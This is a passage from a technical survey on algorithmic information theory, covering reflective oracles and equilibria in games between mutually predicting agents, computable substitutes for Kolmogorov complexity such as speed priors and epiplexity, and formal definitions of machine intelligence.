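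A mixture of these predictors is also in the class. Using the oracle, a machine can calculate each predictor's probabilities to any accuracy, so if the weights are computable and sum to 1, it can calculate the mixture's forecasts and output bits with those probabilities. Weights of the form 2^−K are harder because a program can approximate them only from below, and they sum to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues use a machine that contains its own text. It approximates the mixture's probabilities from below and divides them by the probability that its own completed forecasts give to the data so far, and the oracle assigns the remaining probability. The resulting predictor R belongs to the class and dominates every member of it, which is not possible with any oracle whose answers are fixed.

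Putnam's construction illustrates the difference. Let D be a machine that asks the oracle whether R gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. D is in the class, so R's forecasts must converge to D's probabilities on data that D generates. But whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, D's next bit is certain and R's forecast is off by more than 1/2. If D has a 100-bit description, the expected total squared error is at most about 35, so R makes fewer than about 140 such errors on average. At every other step, R's forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's random answer determines what D prints.

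R is limit computable if the oracle is. A machine with a halting oracle can then still use Putnam's construction to print a sequence that R fails to predict, but this sequence is not random, and no machine with only the reflective oracle can print it.

### Games between players who predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs and each could predict the other, whichever player was going to lose would always switch. If they made these predictions by simulating each other, neither simulation would end.

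With a reflective oracle, one query is enough. Let u₁ and u₀ be a player's expected utilities from actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player describes a machine that simulates the game and prints 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This quantity exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether it exceeds 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

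In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let the first player show heads with probability s and the second with probability t. The formula gives t for the first player and 1 − s for the second. So s must be 1 if t is above 1/2 and 0 if t is below, while t must be 0 if s is above 1/2 and 1 if s is below. Only s = t = 1/2 satisfies both conditions. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

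Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices in any such game form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who need to pick the same side of the road have three equilibria: both drive on the left, both drive on the right, or each tosses a coin. The drivers can run the same programs in all three cases, and the oracle alone determines which equilibrium they play.

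The same method handles ties that a halting oracle cannot always resolve in longer problems. A reflective oracle does not detect ties either, but when actions tie, either answer leads to an optimal action. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every environment whose probabilities are computable with the oracle, some optimal policy is also computable with it, if the discounting is computable. A world that contains several such agents is therefore one of the environments those agents consider.

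#### Learning how the others play

Players usually have to learn one another's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when players who maximise expected utility play an infinitely repeated game, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Such a prior contains "a grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

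It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain a best reply to any mixture of their members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. But Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger class that includes all the computable ones. Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to this class. The game must be computable and infinitely repeated, and players must know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves. Each player predicts each opponent with a dominant mixture over the class and plays a best reply that is computable with the oracle. For every ε > 0, play eventually resembles an equilibrium in which nobody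 can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

If the players don't know the game, best replies are not enough, because a Bayesian agent may never explore. The theorem for this case uses Thompson sampling, in which each player draws an environment at random according to its current probability, follows the best policy for it until later rewards contribute little to the total, and draws again. If the prior weights are computable with the oracle and sum to 1, then in any computable game the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1, even if the players start out unaware that others exist. These strategies can be limit computable.

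John Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorems had made such results seem unlikely. They assume that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions the random strategy takes with more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption. One of its strategies queries the oracle about the t-th machine at step t and does the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the class sometimes takes an action that this strategy never takes.

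Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered payoffs shifted slightly by random real numbers. Exact ties between actions then almost never occur, so rational players do not randomise, and in Matching Pennies they cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable and excludes arbitrary real payoffs. This restriction matters because almost all of Foster and Young's payoffs are uncomputable. With computable payoffs, the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that two actions have exactly equal expected value.

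### Learning rules about part of the data

M can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before. Normalised M learns the rule, but no convergence rate is known. The comparison that failed for M works for R. It compares R with a hybrid that uses R's own forecasts for the unpredictable bits and the rule for the copies. R's forecasts are computable with the oracle, so the hybrid is in the class and R dominates it. R's total loss on the copies is therefore at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant.

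Kusum uses this comparison to prove the theorem about rules that only limit the probability of the next bit. For example, a rule might require that after three 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8, and leave all other bits unrestricted. The hybrid uses R's forecast if it is within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. On data from any source that respects the limits, R's expected loss at each step, in natural logarithms, is higher than the hybrid's by at least twice the squared distance from R's forecast to the permitted interval. R's dominance bounds the total extra loss, so the expected total squared distance is at most about (K · ln 2)/2, where K is the length of a program that computes both limits. A similar theorem covers events in the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

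If the two limits coincide wherever a rule makes a prediction, R's forecasts converge to the rule's. For a rule that names the next bit, this convergence holds on every sequence that obeys the rule and on which the rule makes infinitely many predictions. For a rule that gives probabilities, it holds with probability 1. So if a fair coin produces the odd bits and an uncomputable opponent chooses the even ones, R's forecasts for the odd bits converge to 1/2. Kusum's proof does not show whether the ordinary predictor learns such rules, because M may not dominate the hybrid built from its own forecasts.

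R is also calibrated on every sequence. If R keeps making forecasts in some range, the frequency of 1s at those steps approaches the average forecast. If 60% of the bits were 1s at steps where R's forecasts were close to 1/2, a hybrid that raised those forecasts to about 0.6 would gain roughly 0.029 bits on R at each such step. A hybrid with a 100-bit description could do this for at most about 3,400 steps, ignoring a constant. The correction has to fade out gradually at the edges of the range, because a machine may never be able to tell which side of a sharp boundary R's forecast is on. Calibration alone is a weak property, since a predictor that always gives 1/2 is calibrated on 101010… but never learns the pattern.

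Kusum also constructs a version of R whose forecasts are enough to compute every predictor in the class without consulting the oracle. It assigns each forecast of each predictor to its own history, consisting of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. To store a forecast x, the new predictor gives a 1 a probability of 1/3 + x/3 after that history, so anyone can recover x. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so the change adds at most log2 3 (about 1.6) bits to R's loss.

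### An oracle for a single mixture

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an oracle that answers questions about only one predictor, a particular universal mixture. Each query specifies a history, a bit and a threshold, and the oracle reports whether the mixture gives that bit a probability above the threshold. The mixture covers machines that may query the same oracle, so the definition is again circular, but consistent answers exist. If a machine runs forever, its missing probability stays out of the mixture, as with M, and the oracle cannot assign it to either bit.

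This removes one arbitrary element but restricts the agents. They must all use the prior built into this oracle, whereas a single reflective oracle supports agents with different priors. A machine must also fix the maximum number of queries it will make for its next bit before it consults the oracle. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so the agents plan a limited number of steps ahead and accept a small error. If the planning horizon grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, each agent's forecasts still converge to the truth, and its policy approaches the best one according to those forecasts. With a fixed horizon this can fail, even in a computable environment. It is unknown whether each prior determines a unique mixture of this kind.

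The agents in the paper use one mixture to predict both their own actions and what they observe, so an agent's choice is evidence about the other agents. A world with two copies of one program usually has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs, so it has a higher prior probability. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, an agent can cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues describe players that consider only what their actions cause, and these players defect. Both kinds of agent can use a reflective oracle, so access to one does not determine which way of choosing is right.

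### Sharing and approximating the oracle

The results about games require all players to use the same reflective oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will drive on the left and the other's predicts that both will drive on the right, each oracle is consistent, but the cars collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for human players. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The convergence theorems therefore explain less about how strangers reach an equilibrium than they seem to, because the players start with a common way of resolving every circular prediction.

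Prediction alone does not require other agents to share the oracle, but R still depends on the choice of oracle and universal machine. Two reflective oracles may give different forecasts because they fill in missing probabilities differently. If a computable source generates the data, both versions of R converge to its probabilities, because both classes contain that source, but on other data their forecasts may never agree.

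An ordinary program cannot replace the oracle either. The search that Leike and colleagues describe gives only provisional answers and is extremely slow. Checking the answers at stage k can require running a machine on every sequence of k coin tosses, which at stage 60 is more than 10^18 runs for each machine.

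## Computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

Computing Kolmogorov complexity, K, would require a halting oracle, which no computer has, so a computable measure of complexity needs a different definition. One option is to replace the universal machine with a weaker one whose programs always stop. Another is to keep the universal machine and limit or penalise the time its programs take. Both rule out some of the descriptions that K allows, so the resulting complexity is never lower than K, apart from small terms. The difference depends on the data, and for some infinite sequences it is as large as it can be.

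### Finite-state compression

A finite transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads its input one bit at a time, and the current state and input bit determine what it prints and which state comes next. The transducer always reaches the end of its input, so it has no halting problem.

In *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers* (2010), Calude, Salomaa and Roblot define the finite-state complexity of a string x as the smallest total length of a transducer's code and an input that makes the transducer print x. They count the code because no transducer can simulate all the others. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) explains that a form of the invariance theorem still holds. The transducer that copies its input has an 8-bit code, so a string of n bits has a complexity of at most n + 8. One can find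 the exact value by trying every code and input up to that total length.

The measure misses patterns that require counting. Calude and colleagues consider a string of 5,050 bits in which a hundred 1s are separated by runs of one 0, two 0s and so on up to 99. Their transducer builds each run from blocks of 1, 5, 10, 18, 25 and 50 zeros, and the description takes roughly 2,360 bits, far more than a program with a loop and a counter would need.

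#### Champernowne's sequence

Champernowne's binary sequence, 11011100101…, is formed by writing the positive whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The first million bits contain all the numbers up to about 66,500. A short program prints the sequence, so M's total loss on it is finite.

No finite-state machine can compress the sequence formed by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, … one after another, because it is normal, meaning that every string of k bits appears with a long-run frequency of 2^−k. Shen (2017) sketches the proof in *Automatic Kolmogorov complexity and normality revisited*. All N-bit numbers begin with 1, and their other N − 1 bits run through every combination exactly once. The proportion of 1s among their digits is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2N). This is 62.5% for 4-bit numbers and 52.5% for 20-bit numbers, and it approaches 50% as N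 grows. The same count works for longer patterns, because few of their occurrences include a leading 1 or cross from one number to the next.

An initial segment of the sequence may also end partway through the N-bit numbers, when most of those listed so far may start with 10. But the digits after the first two run through all combinations in each half of the list, and the digits after the first three do so in each quarter. The imbalance is therefore always small compared with the whole segment.

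Shen proves that a sequence is normal if and only if no finite automaton can describe infinitely many of its beginnings in less than some fixed fraction of their length. The automata here act as decompressors, and each description may stand for only a limited number of strings. If a normal sequence is cut into blocks of k bits, all possible blocks are equally frequent. An automaton carries only its state from one block to the next, so a description of the whole sequence contains a separate description of each block. On average, the shortest description of a k-bit block saves at most a constant number of bits. The saving per bit is therefore at most this constant divided by k. Since k can be as large as we like, the automaton can't shorten a normal sequence by any fixed fraction.

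Finite-state predictors fail in the same way, doing no better than coin tossing on Champernowne's sequence, which is normal. By a theorem of Agafonov, which Shen also proves, if a finite automaton selects infinitely many bits of a normal sequence using only the bits before them, the selected bits also form a normal sequence. The theorem applies to the bits that follow each visit to any state the predictor visits infinitely often. In the long run half of those bits are 1s, so whatever probability the predictor gives to a 1 in that state, its average loss there is at least one bit.

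*Normal Sequences with Non-Maximal Automatic Complexity* (2021) reports that normal sequences remain incompressible even if the compressor also has a counter or can move back and forth over its input. The Lempel-Ziv 78 algorithm, which compresses data by building a dictionary of phrases, cannot compress Champernowne's sequence either.

Shen's measure also has no counterpart to the universal machine. One automaton can shorten a long run of 1s by a factor of ten and a larger one by a factor of a hundred, but every automaton has a limit, so none is best. Results also depend on how complexity is defined. *Normal Sequences with Non-Maximal Automatic Complexity* defines a string's complexity as the smallest number of states in an automaton that accepts it and no other string of the same length. By that measure, there is a normal sequence with infinitely many prefixes along which the ratio of complexity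 to length tends to zero.

### A fixed time limit

A time limit on the universal machine is a much milder restriction, because a program that prints Champernowne's sequence is fast as well as short. Let t be a computable function, and let Cᵗ(x|n) be the length of the shortest program that receives n and prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps. Programs need not be self-delimiting here. The measure is computable because one can run every program of up to about n bits for t(n) steps. Changing the universal machine still adds only a constant to the length, but it also changes the time limit, since simulating one machine on another takes extra steps.

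Barzdins's log2 n bound covers the table of any set that a program can list (a 1 for each number in the set and a 0 for each number outside it). He also proved that, for some of these tables, no computable time limit is long enough for such short descriptions to work. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the result exactly. There is a single set that a program can list such that, for every computable time limit t and every n, the first n bits of the set's table have a complexity of at least cₜ · n under that limit, where the constant cₜ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

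We can build a set with this property for all large enough n:

1. List all the programs that might define a time limit, as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. Reserve half the positions in the table for t₁, a quarter for t₂, an eighth for t₃, and so on.
2. Divide the table into stretches, each twice as long as the one before. In each stretch, ask every tⱼ for its time limits for tables that end somewhere in the next stretch.
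3. If tⱼ answers, run all programs with fewer than half as many bits as tⱼ has reserved positions in the stretch, within those limits. In all but the earliest stretches, there are too few of these programs to produce every pattern on the reserved positions. Choose a pattern that none of them produces, and put the positions of its 1s in the set.
4. If tⱼ never answers, its positions stay at 0.

A program can list the set by running all these searches in parallel. If t₃ is a genuine time limit, any program that prints the first n bits within that limit must be at least n/64 bits long once n is large. For a million bits, this minimum would be about 15,600 bits, compared with 20 plus a constant if time is unlimited.

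The halting sequence has the same property if programs need not be self-delimiting. For some constant c, each number i has a program, at most c bits longer than i in binary, that searches the list for i and halts if it finds it. A halting table about 2^c times as long therefore gives the first n bits of the set's table.

Daylight and colleagues prove a related result with the order reversed, so that the time limit is chosen before the sequence. For every computable time limit, there is a computable sequence whose first n bits have complexity at least n/4 − log2 n under that limit, for every n. The sequence can therefore look complex under that limit even though a fixed program prints it.

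#### What this costs a computable predictor

Arithmetic coding turns Barzdins's theorem into a result about prediction. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) describe the required decoder in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. It treats its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It divides that range into intervals, one for each possible string, and each interval's width is the probability that the predictor gives to its string. When the digits read so far confine the number to one string's interval, the decoder prints that string. An interval of width w always contains all the numbers that begin with some sequence of at most log2(1/w) + 2 digits. So a string on which the predictor's log loss is L has a description of at most L + 2 bits.

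If the predictor is computable, the decoder finishes within some computable time limit t. (If a program cannot calculate the probabilities exactly, one can round them at the cost of a constant.) On Barzdins's sequence, then, for some constant c,

L ≥ cₜ · n − c

Every computable predictor suffers a loss proportional to n on this sequence, while M's loss is of the order of log n. Putnam's construction needed a new sequence for each predictor, but this one works against all of them. Because the sequence is uncomputable, it does not give any computable predictor the kind of advantage over the others that Putnam's sequences do. A slow predictor can have a much lower loss than a fast one, because its constant cₜ may be very small.

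### Penalising time

A fixed limit rejects any program that finishes one step too late. Levin's measure Kt lets programs run for as long as they like but charges for the time:

Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p of |p| + log2 t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A 100-bit program that takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion) has a total of 140 bits, and so does a 130-bit program that takes 2^10 steps. Kt is computable because a program that contains x and prints it gives an upper bound only a little greater than the length of x. A search can ignore every program that is longer than this bound, or whose running time has a base-2 logarithm above it.

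Schmidhuber turned the idea into a prior in 2002. His speed prior uses a procedure that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so p prints x in that phase exactly when its cost |p| + log2 t(p, x) is at most i. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the speed prior equals

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−2|p| / t(p, x)

and they propose a variant that is closer to M:

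S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x)

S_Kt and M both sum over the programs that print x. The only difference is that S_Kt divides each program's weight by its running time. As a result, S_Kt gives the strings that take more than t steps to generate a total probability of at most 1/t.

#### Which sources the speed priors learn

Suppose the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt's expected extra log loss against μ is of the order of log n after n bits. M's is at most a constant. The difference comes from the charge for time. A program that takes n³ steps to print n bits loses 3 · log2 n bits' worth of weight, or about 60 bits after a million. In terms of wrong guesses, if a forecaster who knows μ expects to make E of them, S_Kt makes at most

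E + 2D + 2√(E · D)

where D is of the order of log n. If μ is deterministic, E is zero, and the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically.

S_Fast has a similar guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. For random sources, the proof fails because of the factor of 2 in S_Fast's exponent. Most results of n coin tosses have no description much shorter than n bits, so the bound only guarantees them a probability of about 2^−2n under S_Fast, when the true probability is 2^−n. The resulting limit on the extra loss grows in proportion to n, which is too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually lacks the guarantee that S_Kt has for random sources.

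Both speed priors favour sources that are quick to simulate. If a program takes 2^n steps to print n bits, its weight is at most 2^−n, the probability of getting the same bits by coin tossing. M, by contrast, learns such a sequence as easily as any other with a program of the same length. Because the speed priors are computable, Barzdins's theorem applies to them, and their loss on his sequence is proportional to n.

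#### What the speed priors cost to compute

Filan and colleagues estimate both priors by running the phases in order and adding up their contributions. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. Later phases can add at most 2^−k to S_Fast, so ten phases, or 18,434 steps, bring the error below 1/1000. For S_Kt the limit is 2/(k + 1), which shrinks more slowly because many long programs run quickly. Reaching 1/1000 takes 1,999 phases and more than 2^2000 steps.

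An estimate is useful only if its error is small compared with the probability being estimated, which may be around 2^−n for a string of n bits. The method therefore takes exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt, which has the stronger guarantee. If a program can print the data in polynomial time, these times fall to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt.

Putnam's argument, adapted from computability to polynomial time, shows that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time on all strings. If S_Kt were, the diagonal sequence, which contradicts each of its predictions, would also be computable in polynomial time. S_Kt would then have to make only logarithmically many mistakes on a sequence it always predicts wrongly, which is a contradiction. Filan and colleagues contrast the speed priors with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that does run in polynomial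 time. Its user must choose in advance a limit on the source's running time, and the guarantee does not cover sources that exceed it.

### Efficient prediction and cryptography

Whether any method can learn every polynomial-time source in polynomial time depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert for typical inputs. Modern cryptography assumes that they exist, and a proof that they do would imply P ≠ NP.

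A pseudorandom generator, which can be built from any one-way function, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell apart from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the generator and seed together form a short program for the output, so M's total log loss is at most about 256 bits plus a constant. An efficient predictor does hardly better than chance on each bit, so its total loss is almost a million bits. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can learn to predict every sequence that efficient programs generate.

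Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, announced the converse, that efficient extrapolation is usually possible if no one-way functions exist. Their argument uses a time-bounded version of M, which is the probability that a universal machine prints a given string when it reads random bits and is stopped after t steps. The function that turns the random bits into the output is easy to compute. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can therefore usually work backwards from the data to random bits that would have produced them, choosing almost evenly among all the possibilities. It can then estimate the probability of the next bit by repeating this many times and running the machine on each result to see what comes next. They conclude that any level of technology allows "either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both".

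Their paper left out most of the details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, give a full proof that one-way functions do not exist if and only if an efficient algorithm can learn every source of this kind. Pessiland is a hypothetical world where typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist. Their learner needs no description of the source. If the source starts from a hidden state of s bits, the number of observations needed to come within ε of the right probabilities at a randomly chosen time, with probability 1 − δ, is s/(ε²δ) up to a constant factor. For a 1,000-bit state and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million observations, ignoring the constant.

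The running time of Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithms depends on the data's computational depth. A string's depth is −log2 of its time-bounded probability minus its complexity K, which is roughly how much simpler the string would look with unlimited time. They prove that an efficient random process is very unlikely to produce a string whose depth is much more than logarithmic. In contrast, the prefixes of Barzdins's sequence have depth nearly proportional to their length, because their complexity is very low but their time-bounded probability is exponentially small under every computable time limit.

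The conflict is specific to limits on time. If one limits the machine's memory instead, a restricted version of M dominates every source that uses slightly less memory, and a machine with about the same amount of memory can calculate this version. Impagliazzo and Levin note, however, that the calculation may take exponential time.

With unlimited time, describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when this symmetry fails, on average, for a time-bounded complexity that allows randomised programs. Multiplication is a familiar candidate for such a failure. Given two large primes, their product takes almost no extra bits to describe, but someone who sees the product first may find the primes as hard to predict as random numbers.

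### What a bounded observer can learn

Pseudorandom strings have low complexity even with a time limit on programs, because the generator and its seed form a short, fast program for the output. Their Cᵗ and Kt are low even if this program is practically impossible to find. K also doesn't distinguish structure from noise, since a string of coin tosses has a higher complexity than a novel of the same length.

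An older measure, sophistication, does separate the two. It is roughly the complexity of the simplest set in which the string is a typical member. But it puts no limit on computation time, and because it exceeds K by at most a constant, no fixed set of axioms can prove that it is large for any particular string.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that makes this separation for an observer with limited time. They fix a time limit T and consider every program that defines a probability distribution and can both draw samples from it and calculate its probabilities within T. Among these, they choose the program P that minimises

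|P| + expected log loss of P on the data

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that if T is polynomial, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the same entropy and epiplexity as coin tosses. The program must assign probabilities without access to the seed, so the short description that gives the output low Cᵗ and Kt does not lower its time-bounded entropy.

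#### Structure that computation creates

By the definition of K, a computable procedure can raise a string's complexity by at most about the procedure's length. But a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits to n bits raises time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits, which can be much more than the generator's length.

Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.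 The three rules are about equally easy to write down and to run, so K hardly distinguishes them.

In a further experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly and others could work through the intermediate rows. At low computing budgets the direct models did better, and they learned more and more about the patterns that move and collide along the row. Above a certain budget the step-by-step models suddenly did better, apparently because they had enough compute to apply the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. K reflects the short rule whatever the budget, so it leaves out what an observer without enough compute to run the rule has to learn instead.

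A good predictor may also need to be more complex than the program that generates the data. When Finzi and colleagues hid h of the starting cells in the cellular automaton rule 30, the models' loss fell to about h bits, but the computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. Predicting the outcome requires working out what the hidden cells contained, even though the program that hides them is trivial.

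The order of the data also affects the estimates of both measures. In records of chess games, both estimates were higher when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them. Models trained on the position-first records did as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the other order, and were better at judging who was ahead.

These results depend on estimates, since nobody can search all programs. Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. Their simpler method, which they describe as heuristic, uses the area between a network's training curve and its final loss. They can prove only a much weaker result about high epiplexity: if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, which is very little structure for a large dataset. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that a model will do well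 on any given new task. The measure applies to a distribution, so unlike K, it cannot assign a complexity to a single string.

### The case for and against K

The substitutes disagree most clearly on three sequences. The table gives the approximate size of each measure for the first n bits, given n. The generator is secure and has a typical k-bit seed, and the polynomial time limit is long enough to run it.

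| Measure | Champernowne's sequence | Barzdins's sequence | Pseudorandom generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | constant | log2 n | at most k |
| Kt | order of log n | proportional to n | at most k, plus order of log n |
| Complexity with a polynomial time limit | constant | proportional to n | at most k |
| Description length for a fixed finite automaton | n | proportional to n | n |
| Log loss of the best polynomial-time predictor | constant | proportional to n | n |

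K is the smallest measure in every column, up to small terms, and the only one that does not depend on a choice of resources. The others require a choice of automaton, time limit or penalty for running time. This penalty matters even without a time limit. S_Fast and S_Kt differ only in how they weigh a program's length against its running time, yet S_Kt provably learns random sources and S_Fast may not.

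The invariance theorem says that changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, but this bound is of little help for short strings. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for any fixed length, a suitable version of M can give the strings of that length any probability distribution.

K does not include computation time. This is an advantage for measuring the regularities in data regardless of who reads them, but a serious defect for measuring what a particular reader can learn. An encrypted archive has barely higher K than the original text, although a reader without the key can learn nothing from it. Finzi and colleagues' measures better reflect what a reader can learn, but their values depend on the reader's computing power.

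Estimates of K also come without error bounds. A compressor gives an upper bound on K, but for Champernowne's sequence the Lempel-Ziv 78 bound is too high by almost the entire length of the data, and one cannot tell this from the compressor's output. With S_Fast and S_Kt, by contrast, one can stop after any phase and know how much the remaining phases could add.

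## Finite models and tests of intelligence

Kolmogorov complexity also underlies a proposed definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summed up the informal definitions of psychologists and AI researchers as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

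The sum runs over all computable environments μ that give a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ's number in a list of environments. The weights 2^−K(μ) sum to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

AIXI, which plans with the same weights, has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. They leave open how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

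No program can calculate Υ. The weights depend on K, the sum is infinite, and no program can decide in general whether another program's rewards will ever add up to more than 1. Legg and Hutter reply that they are defining intelligence, not designing a test, and they compare their measure to the definition of a random sequence. If we called a sequence random whenever it passed some fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept fully and accept that every test of it will be incomplete.

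### The case for a finite model

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proposed a finite replacement. He relied on the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimates that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information and has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. If so, the universe is a finite state machine with no more than 2^(10^90) states, and a measure of intelligence does not need Turing machines with unlimited tapes.

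Hibbard also cites Pei Wang, who argued in 1995 that limited resources belong to the definition of intelligence. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI has unlimited computation, so by this definition it is not an extreme case of intelligence.

Wang's argument is the stronger of the two because the limits it describes apply to every agent that anyone could build. A deterministic machine with N states and no input must either halt within N steps or repeat a state and run forever, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. But if N is 2^(10^90), running the machine for N steps would take far more than the 10^120 operations the universe allows, so the solution has no practical use.

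In Hibbard's model, the environments are all finite state machines with a number of states between a lower and an upper limit. Machines with the same number of states share a fixed weight equally, and the agent's score is its average reward over a limited number of steps. The lower limit keeps a few very simple environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the sum finite, so more complex environments can have greater weight than simple ones. Hibbard sees this as an advantage because the programs in Legg and Hutter's measure serve as questions, and longer programs are usually harder questions. Solomonoff used programs as answers, where preferring short ones makes more sense.

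The score is computable, though the number of environments is large. A machine with ten states, two actions, two observations and two rewards has 20 state-action pairs, each with 40 possible results, so there are 40^20 (about 10^32) such machines.

A more serious problem with the model, which Hibbard proves, is that all agents get the same score if the environments never return to an earlier state before the time limit. Changing the reward for one action in one state of any machine gives another machine in the class with the same weight. An agent meets that state at most once and sees nothing beforehand that distinguishes the two machines, so every reward is equally common at every step, whatever the agent does. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant agent and a random one both score 1/2.

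Hibbard thinks the real universe satisfies this condition because, by the second law of thermodynamics, it never returns exactly to an earlier state. He therefore revised the model to weight environments by the length of their programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. The revised model is still finite and computable, but it again depends on a preference for short programs and a choice of language.

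### Lookup tables

The opposing argument is that finite models remove the distinction between computable and uncomputable functions. Dobrev (2025) points out in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition* that every finite function is computable, because a program can contain a table of its values. This applies even to the halting problem for programs up to a fixed length, although nobody may know which table is correct. Dobrev accepts that real computers are finite state machines but prefers to treat them as having unlimited memory, because this makes the theory simpler and more interesting.

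The same reasoning applies to AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of Υ that discounts later rewards, and prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. An agent can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps and act arbitrarily afterwards. If the reward at step k has weight 0.99^k, a table for the first 459 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. Even if the environment can send only two different percepts, this table has about 10^138 entries, far more than Lloyd's 10^90 bits could hold, and no general procedure could compute them.

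Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses unbounded domains to separate memorising from knowing. He defines a system's intelligence density as

log2 (number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits

A system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit, and memorises it if the description has to grow with the number of outputs. For example, a multiplication table for one-digit numbers has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. A table for numbers of up to two digits has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits each, and its density is about 0.0001. Long multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the one-digit table. Its density is about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer.

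On any fixed range of numbers, the table and the method give the same answers, so the sharp distinction between them exists only in the limit. Choi accepts the surprising consequence that a circuit that adds n-bit numbers doesn't know addition, even though it never makes a mistake on those numbers, because wider numbers would need a bigger circuit.

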